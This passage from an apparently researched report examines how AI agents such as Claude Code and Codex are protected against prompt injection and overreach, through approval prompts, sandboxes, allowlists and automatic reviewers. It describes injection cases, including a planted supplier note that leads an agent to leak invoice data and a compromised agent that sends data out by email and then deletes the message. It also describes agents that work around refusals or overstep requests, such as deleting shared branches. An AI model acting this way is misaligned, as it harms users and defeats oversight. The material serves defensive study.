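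Those results depend on complete tool records. When some were missing and the monitor blocked whatever it could not verify, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Attacks adapted to the monitor raised the number of forbidden actions from 6 to 12 in 120 runs. The rule is deliberately cautious. A file inherits an input's origin even if none of the sensitive content survives in it, so the monitor may restrict a harmless total because it was computed from private figures.

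The simplest defence is to remove one element of the combination. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, prefers to find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This works even if every attack succeeds in redirecting the model, but it makes the agent less useful. A hotel agent with no card and no email can still search for and compare hotels, but the user has to make the booking herself, much as she would with the chatbot. A builder can recover some of the lost usefulness by splitting the job, for example by having one agent read the web without holding the card and ordinary software make the booking after the user has confirmed the hotel, dates and price.

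### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer and scans incoming content. Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. The testers used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with goals such as data theft and financial fraud, and ran each one ten times.

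| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 attempts |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Nearly all of Claude's resistance in this test came from the model rather than from auto mode. If the 0.09% averages the same three models, it means two attacks succeeded in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost no room for improvement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review blocked more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded with full access.

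The results allow only a limited comparison between the companies. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, so these figures do not describe OpenAI's current products.

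Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios and repeating one gives little evidence about a different attack. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. Counting each scenario once raises that limit to about 4%, and even that holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. The testers had tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who can study the current model, see what fails and try again is not limited to those attacks.

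Willison welcomed the results but asked for independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an attack on auto mode found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. One tailored attack does not establish an average success rate, but it does show that attacks can succeed more often than the earlier result of zero. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider in simulated office work. PromptArmor sells security services, so it too has an interest in its result.

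Test software can also exaggerate the danger. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found that a reported attack success rate of 62.8% against Llama 3.1 8B fell to zero once the researchers corrected their test harness. Some attacks had never reached the model, and the scoring had been faulty. Readers of any such figure need to know whether the agent saw the planted text and whether a harmful action followed.

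### Whether users notice

A user cannot count on the agent's final reply to reveal a hijacking. Attackers in the Gray Swan competition usually had to hide what they had done, and they succeeded thousands of times. In the only successful attack on a leading model in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, the agent sent the data out and reported only that it had finished the user's task. The trace may contain the evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues consider most traces too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

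In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice that an agent has been compromised. They compromised an agent and had 303 participants use it for realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate or answering email. Most of the nine scenarios used prompt injection, and the others tampered with the agent's memory or tools. Each person did three tasks and then answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual.

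Even counting those who answered "unsure", only 8.6% of people who saw just a general disclaimer at the start noticed anything, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The paper's text reports about 100 people per warning, but a table lists 183, 60 and 60, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain, though detection was clearly low either way.

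About half of these participants used language models every day, and the largest occupational group worked in IT. People with technical expertise noticed attacks slightly less often than others (6.8% compared with 9.6% under the weakest warning), though the groups are too small to show that expertise makes people less likely to notice. Many participants concentrated on finishing the job. Some who missed an attack trusted the agent more afterward because they took the warning they had seen as a sign that the system was well protected.

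Even the 25% may be optimistic, because the alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, whereas in real use some other defence would first have to detect the problem. The alert helped most where people could check the output easily. When an agent answered a question with sources, the alert raised the share of participants who noticed the problem from 9.8% to 50%. In the email task, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The compromised agent in that task leaked private information by email and then deleted the message, so a participant who checked the mailbox would not have found it.

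## What people catch when they approve actions one at a time

Participants in Li and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves which of the agent's actions to check more closely. Approval prompts make part of that decision for the user by stopping the agent at particular actions. Hossain and colleagues call them the simplest and most common safeguard for agents. A prompt protects the user only if it contains the fact that makes the action wrong and she is still reading the prompts when it appears. Neither condition held reliably in experiments published in 2026.

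### From a pending action to a decision

A prompt usually lets the user allow a tool call once, allow similar calls from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the harness tells the model, which typically looks for another way to finish the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners handle such requests, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) spoke to a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new route respected the refusals. A refusal blocks only one call, even if the user meant to rule out the whole approach. An agent booking a hotel could likewise try a second site after the user refuses a payment on the first.

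According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask only whether to allow an action, with no context, and most show a raw command on a single line. Products use more informative displays for file edits and whole plans, such as a before-and-after view of the file or an outline of the plan, but the commands that make up most approval prompts get the least explanation.

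*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt contained a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it did not, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. One of the possible answers would also have stopped Codex from asking about that editing command again, although the command can change other files too. Short commands can be even harder to judge. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt shows only the script's name, and approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

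Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, some of which described flaws that had not yet caused harm. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). People seldom post about a prompt that worked, so these numbers do not show how often review fails. They do suggest that many users respond to a stream of prompts by turning the prompts off.

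### A permitted action that completes a forbidden task

An approval prompt can be short, clear and accurate and still omit what the user needs to know. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. If she allows the request, the auditor receives the raw data she wanted to withhold.

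A reviewer can recognise a *local violation*, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, from the user's restrictions and the pending action alone. To recognise a *cumulative violation*, the reviewer also needs the record of what has happened so far. An approval prompt that describes only the pending action cannot reveal a cumulative violation, however carefully the user reads it. The hotel booking for the wrong week was a similar case.

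### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to supply the missing information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests to approve or refuse, which makes 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- The *conventional prompt* gave a short description of the action.
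- The *detailed prompt* added the exact arguments of the tool call.
- The *log* added the user's original restrictions and all earlier events in order of time.
- The *ledger* contained the same facts as the log, but arranged them around the consequence of the pending action.

In the invoice case, the ledger listed raw invoice rows as the source of the attachment and the approved auditor as its intended recipient. The volunteer had to decide whether sending it would break the restriction.

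| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 points from the conventional prompt to the ledger, and 22.5 of those points came from adding information. The last step, from the log to the ledger, only rearranged that information, and its effect is less certain. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the kind of task, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Each interface had only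 20 users, and the researchers treat the whole analysis as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

Volunteers with the ledger still approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations and 7 of 40 local ones, which they could have recognised from the request itself. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. A single sentence about the consequence may leave out too much when data has passed through several files.

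People with more information also approved fewer legitimate requests (85.8%, down from 91.7%). Half the requests in the test were unsafe, and when unsafe requests are rarer, a larger share of refusals will be mistaken. Suppose that 3 of an agent's 300 actions break the rules and that the user decides as the volunteers did with the ledger. On average, she would stop about two of the three but also refuse about 42 of the 297 legitimate actions, so about 19 in 20 of her refusals would be mistakes. In practice, she would probably start to approve more readily and let more unsafe actions through.

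Careful review also takes longer. At 33 seconds each, 300 approvals take 2 hours and 45 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 20 minutes at the conventional prompt's 16 seconds. An agent can execute hundreds of operations in one session, so carefully approving each one could use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Software can do some of this checking. Hossain and colleagues' file-tracking monitor produces the kind of facts in the ledger. They tested the monitor separately on 120 points at which an agent was about to break a rule. It raised an alert at 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" at six where its evidence was incomplete. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alarms. It caught 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. When the researchers removed its running record of earlier events, it caught only 20.0% of the cumulative ones, which suggests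 that even a program needs more than the pending action to detect most of them.

Comparing the action with the user's own restrictions also mattered. Without that step, the monitor caught 37.5% of cumulative violations and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute. The test used scripted variants of only 24 attacks, and the volunteers saw only correct statements. People might trust a ledger too much if it contained confident but false statements, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study that uses deliberately faulty ledgers.

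### One dangerous command in a session

Hossain's volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half of what they saw was unsafe. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested something closer to the usual situation by showing each person a single planted danger among ordinary prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

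Anthropic compared the testers with the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands. The testers stopped 143 (13.6%), and the reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and subtraction gives the other figures in the table.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
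| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the person's decision to the reviewer's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. If people had caught commands independently of the reviewer, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 it allowed, instead of 6. The commands that got past the reviewer apparently tended to look harmless to people too. An organisation that puts a tired user behind an automatic reviewer would therefore underestimate how many commands get through if it multiplied the two failure rates.

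The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

The artificial setting may have made the testers look more careless than they are. They were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of developers said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew that someone was watching them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

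Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most Claude Code subscribers. The headline figures measure only how many dangerous commands were caught, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its reviewer would have stopped in the same sessions.

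Anthropic found a smaller gap in the same direction in data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. Willison, who often warns about the security of agents, accepted that constant approval does not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

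People would have had to catch more than six times as many commands as they did to match the reviewer. The setting seems unlikely to explain all of that gap, and the rarity of dangerous commands probably explains part of it. Even with the conventional prompt, Hossain's volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests when half of the requests were unsafe, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

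### How developers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). Many look at one part of the request, most often the file name. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

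The survey respondents use sensible but limited rules of thumb. Most look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%), and two-thirds are less likely to allow something that does not fit the task. Many would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), or full administrative control of the machine (56.1%).

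A cumulative violation can get past all of these rules. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to let an agent read than do other things. In the invoice case, the agent first reads rows it needs for its task, then writes them to a file in its own workspace, and finally sends a message to an approved recipient. Each step is limited and expected. Reading is also not always harmless because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, nobody can make an agent "unread" a password.

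Some people also approve quickly because checking would cancel out the time the agent saves. One interviewee said that approving every step defeats the purpose of working faster, and another described skipping review to meet a three-hour deadline. Making the prompt clearer will not give the user more time. Because users may approve actions without checking them, Salerno and colleagues warn builders not to treat a long run of approvals as proof that the user wants the agent to do the same thing in future.

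### Decisions that people judge better

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Neither number measures how well they judge. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, and Anthropic says most prompts are probably for routine commands. The rejections do show that the same users will push back on the overall approach. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. They may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting more detail or having changed their minds.

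People can misjudge plans too. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out. The six simulated tasks were everyday ones, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Many participants trusted plausible plans that contained mistakes. One plan put two actions into a single step, so the agent missed a transaction. Nobody got the right result when they couldn't edit that plan, and only 10% to 13% did when they could. Editing also lowered the average scores of the three plans that started with a perfect 5, to between 4.3 and 4.8. A 39% rejection rate is therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they reject the right ones.

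In one of those tasks, the agent tended to choose a travel itinerary that did not match the request. The results were correct 3% to 6% of the time when the agent carried out the plan alone, and 22% to 23% of the time when participants could correct its actions as it worked. Anyone who compared the itinerary with the task description could have seen the mistake, but most participants missed it or failed to correct it. The agents in this study are now old, but the difficulty of checking an agent's choices does not depend only on the model.

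People without a technical background can judge individual actions fairly well when the prompt describes consequences they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 nontechnical participants approve or refuse each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described every action in plain language, including the recipient, data or amount involved. Participants blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1% of the required ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

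Participants allowed some unrequested actions much more often than others. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which costs nothing and might be useful. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Between 32% and 35% allowed each of the other five: buying insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, and reading private messages. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because Yan counts any action the task did not require as overreach, and a participant may have liked the idea of phoning the airport.

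Yan's participants had some advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw 18 prompts instead of 50 or more, encountered unrequested actions frequently, and had answered questions about similar actions beforehand. Yan's results therefore do not show that plain wording would keep people alert through a working day. They are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that alerts helped most when participants could easily check what the agent had produced. A person can quickly tell whether she wants to spend 25 dollars on a lounge pass, but she may have to work out what a hidden script does before she can judge a shell command.

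Fewer, better-placed decisions can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared checking an agent's work only at the end with checking it at intervals. Their method chooses the intervals by estimating how long it takes to confirm a step, find a mistake, correct it and redo the work that followed. Frequent checks waste time when nothing is wrong, while a late check can mean repeating most of the task. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the spaced checks, which reduced task time by 13.54%. The method suits work that the agent can redo, but a payment or an email needs a check before it is sent, whatever the schedule.

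People are therefore most useful for judging whether they want a particular result, provided they are asked infrequently and told the consequence in terms they can check. They are poor at finding a dangerous command in a long series, and they cannot judge a file's history if the prompt leaves it out. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if such requests are rare enough for someone to read them properly. For the hotel agent, a builder could let the searches run uninterrupted and ask for approval once, before payment. That prompt should show the booking details next to the user's original request and identify her calendar as the source of the dates, so that she has a reason to check whether the entry is still correct.

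## Permissions set in advance and automatic checks on actions

If the user approves only the payment, the rest of the hotel agent's run needs other controls. A builder can decide in advance which tools the agent may call, which files and accounts it can reach, and how much it may spend. These limits do not weaken as a session goes on, but the agent can stay within them and still make a booking the user did not want. Some products therefore add an automatic reviewer, as Claude Code does in auto mode.

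### Allowlists

An *allowlist* names the tools or commands that an agent may use without asking. Claude Code also has "ask" rules, which require approval, and "deny" rules, which block a call. The harness applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so if a company denies every command for its cloud provider, an employee cannot make an exception for one of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness enforces these rules, not the model, so an instruction in the prompt affects what the model tries to do but not what the harness permits.

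A rule that removes a whole tool is dependable, but it also blocks every legitimate use of that tool. Narrower rules are less dependable. Rules for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) compare text, and the same instruction can usually be written in more than one way. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule covers the usual form of a command and is not a security boundary around the program.

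Many of the rules people want cannot be expressed as permission patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in plain language in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. An automatic classifier estimated that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human annotators found that even this was much too high. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects. The builder of a hotel-booking agent would have the same difficulty with "never book a non-refundable room" if the booking tool had no field for the cancellation terms.

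### Narrow credentials and caps

A credential is a password, key or card number that gives an agent access to a service. If the credential is limited, the service can refuse an action even when the harness allows it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub credential out of the agent's workspace. The agent gets a substitute that works only with an intermediary program. That program checks that the agent is sending code to the branch (working copy) chosen for the task, then attaches the real credential.

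The hotel agent could similarly have a card number that works once, for up to 300 euros. The agent could not book a second room or a luxury suite, but the 260-euro booking for the wrong week would still go through. Somebody also has to create a narrow credential for each kind of task, and where a service offers only full access, the builder has to supply the intermediary.

Zhou and colleagues' review of agent design lists caps on steps, cost, running time, and the layers of sub-agents an agent may start. A cap guarantees an upper bound on one type of loss, provided it applies to the right total. For example, a limit of 300 euros per task still allows 15,000 euros of spending over 50 tasks. A cap may also stop a legitimate job halfway, such as after the agent has bought a flight but before it has found a room. A spending cap does not prevent harm that involves no spending, such as an email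 to the wrong person.

### Sandboxes

A *sandbox* is a restricted area in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic says a sandbox has to restrict both, because an agent with open network access could send private keys to a stranger, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to gain network access. Within those limits the agent can work without asking for approval, and sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

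The protection depends on what runs inside the sandbox. As Anthropic described Claude Code's sandbox in May 2026, users had to switch it on, and it covered shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools. By default, sandboxed commands could read most of the computer. If the sandbox could not start, the default was to show a warning and run the commands without it. Codex has a stricter default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs in a sandbox on the user's machine with network access turned off.

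Some programs do not work in a sandbox, so users exempt them, and someone has to decide whether to allow each new network address. Even a working sandbox only reduces the damage. Anthropic notes that an agent can still spoil a project it has permission to edit and, if it has any network access, leak what it can read. Sandboxes suit programming because most of the work happens in one folder. They would do less for the hotel agent, whose most expensive mistake is an ordinary request to a booking site it must be able to reach.

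### Tiers by reversibility

Builders can also sort actions by how easy they are to undo. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because programmers can normally restore earlier versions. The automatic reviewer checks most other actions, including most shell commands and web requests.

Sorting actions into tiers by reversibility reserves checks for the actions where a mistake would last, but only if the builder puts each action in the right tier. Whether an action is reversible often depends on the circumstances. A command that discards recent changes destroys the user's work unless she has saved it elsewhere. Claude Code therefore looks for unsaved work before such a command runs and passes the result to the reviewer. A hotel booking is reversible at a flexible rate but not at the cheapest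 one, even though the agent calls the same tool for both.

### How permissions widen in use

Permissions tend to grow because users add them when a prompt annoys them and rarely have a reason to remove them. If a Claude Code user answers a prompt for a shell command with "don't ask again", the harness saves a rule that applies to all later sessions in that project. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

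Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same access. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, about 48% of all users had given the agent almost unlimited command access, and in the second about 24%.

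OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file gave standing permission to start another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, because they would let commands skip the reviewer, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. As a result, a user who follows Anthropic's advice and switches to manual approval for a high-stakes change also brings back her old rules. If one of them allows all Python commands, those commands may run without a prompt or a review.

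### What an agent can do and what its user meant

These controls limit what an agent can do, but the user usually intends something much narrower. Many failures are actions that the controls permit and the user didn't intend. In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

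A stricter permission would have prevented either action, but it would also have prevented the same action when the user wanted it. Anthropic calls the agent's behaviour in such cases "overeager" because the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than she authorised. A check can catch this only by comparing the action with what she asked for.

### How an automatic reviewer works

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review the agent's actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, in the current version, the CLAUDE.md instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a bad action. It also does not receive the results of tool calls, which may contain text planted by an attacker. Without this information, the reviewer sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. For example,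 if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

The review has two stages:

1. A fast check gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it does not object, the action runs.
2. If it does object, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only this second answer can block the action.

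The reviewer is instructed to check what an action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. For example, asking the agent to tidy a project does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history unless the user names that operation. If the reviewer refuses an action, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer route without working around the block. The user can also explicitly approve the action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action does not run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent keeps working in that case, whereas in March the harness ended such runs.

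Codex's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. This helps it determine where a job number came from, but also exposes it to outside text. Anthropic found that its own reviewer did worse on overeager actions when given such material. The Trajectory Labs test ran both reviewers on the same injection scenarios, but each was checking a different agent, so the results do not show which design is better.

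Codex's reviewer also handles fewer actions, because it considers only those that would cross the sandbox boundary or otherwise need approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

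### Error rates

Anthropic published error rates for its reviewer in March 2026. The company measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 are dangerous in this way. The full reviewer would block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions and miss about three of the dangerous ones, or between two and six over that interval. The first stage alone would miss only one or two, but it would block nearly 850 harmless actions. In this example, Anthropic's choice of the full reviewer means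 accepting about two more misses to avoid some 800 interruptions. A company whose agents can delete customer records might accept more interruptions in order to miss fewer dangerous actions.

In the same example, only 17 of about 57 blocked actions would be dangerous, so a refusal is weak evidence of danger. Vorwerck reports for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions made up of 26 harmless actions would contain at least one refusal. The Gusto figure therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer blocked any dangerous actions.

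In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but every rewording it tried did more harm than good. It says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

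Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. The 90.3% figure comes from synthetic cases, so it does not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's. The 99.1% figure may count some correct refusals as errors, since users approve things they should not.

Later tests of Claude Code were more favourable than the March figures, but they measured different things. Among flagged sessions from May and June, serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity. Because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, a mode's percentage would fall if the safety systems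 flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Apollo shared the successful ones, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, though the 7% figure includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. The reviewer also improved on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. There, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, and it does not report whether the improved reviewer also blocked more harmless actions.

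### Who decides on the settings

The vendor chooses the default permission mode, and Anthropic changed Claude Code's default quickly. It introduced automatic review in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to turn on (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August, automatic review became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions that Anthropic has configured for the US health privacy law HIPAA.

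Anthropic said in October that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. The evidence it had published covered only Claude Code. An office worker's agent is more likely to send a wrong email than to delete a database, and the Claude Code results do not show how well the reviewer catches wrong emails.

The deployer can change the default or restrict what employees may choose. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Companies can also turn auto mode off or prevent employees from bypassing checks. However, some company settings are less firm than they look. The table shows what an employee can do about each setting in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation.

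| Company setting | What an employee can do |
|---|---|
| Deny rule in the company's managed settings | Nothing, since her own settings cannot override it |
| "Hard" block in the reviewer's instructions | Leave auto mode and decide on the action herself |
| "Soft" block in the reviewer's instructions | Add her own exception, or ask for the exact action |
| Folders that sandboxed commands may change | Add more folders |

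Even a hard block relies on a model to recognise the forbidden action, because companies write these rules in ordinary language. Only the deny rule runs as conventional code, and it can express far less. A company that wants to forbid deployments on Fridays may therefore have to choose between a rule that covers the right cases and one that nobody can override. In Codex, if the company's instructions to the reviewer conflict with the user's, the company's take precedence.

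If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" (send code to the server), the reviewer blocks such actions until the user lifts the restriction. The reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, because the harness does not store it as a rule. When the harness shortens a long conversation to save space, the message may disappear, and the user would have no particular reason to notice.

Users may not even know which controls apply to them. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default puts someone in auto mode, and people who had chosen another mode may get a one-time question. Users can easily forget such a notice by the time something goes wrong. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer who had evidently learned of the reviewer from a usage report rather than from its decisions asked what it did, which model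 it used and whether anyone could turn it off. One post is too little evidence to judge how common such confusion is.

### When one company supplies the agent and the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI each supply both the agent and the model that checks it. One objection is that two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, as in Huyut's simulated bank, where a second copy of the agent's model caught none of the failures over withdrawal deadlines. Another is that Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, which Anthropic sells as an advantage. Anthropic also decides how cautious the reviewer should be and publishes most of the evidence about how well the reviewer works.

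Trębacz and colleagues reply that the agent and the reviewer have different jobs. The agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. A separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve. This is a good answer to the concern that an agent will excuse its own behaviour, and Anthropic strengthens it by withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer. It does not address the concern about shared mistakes, since a model can misread "clean up the PR" in either job.

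Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and code, and Claude Code users can print the rules their reviewer applies. Apollo's hidden test set was a real check on Anthropic's improvements, although Anthropic paid for the work and reported the results. No one independent of the two companies has yet measured both kinds of error on real actions. Until someone does, deployers have little basis for relying on a particular miss rate, though they have good reason to think that automatic review works better than the inattentive clicking it replaced.

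Deployers can reduce their dependence on the vendor by adding their own controls. Gusto routes its agents' connections to other services through a separate program that restricts their permissions, and one of its engineers switches to manual checks for work on live systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright. One of them also began building an independent reviewer that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, but he shelved it when auto mode came out.

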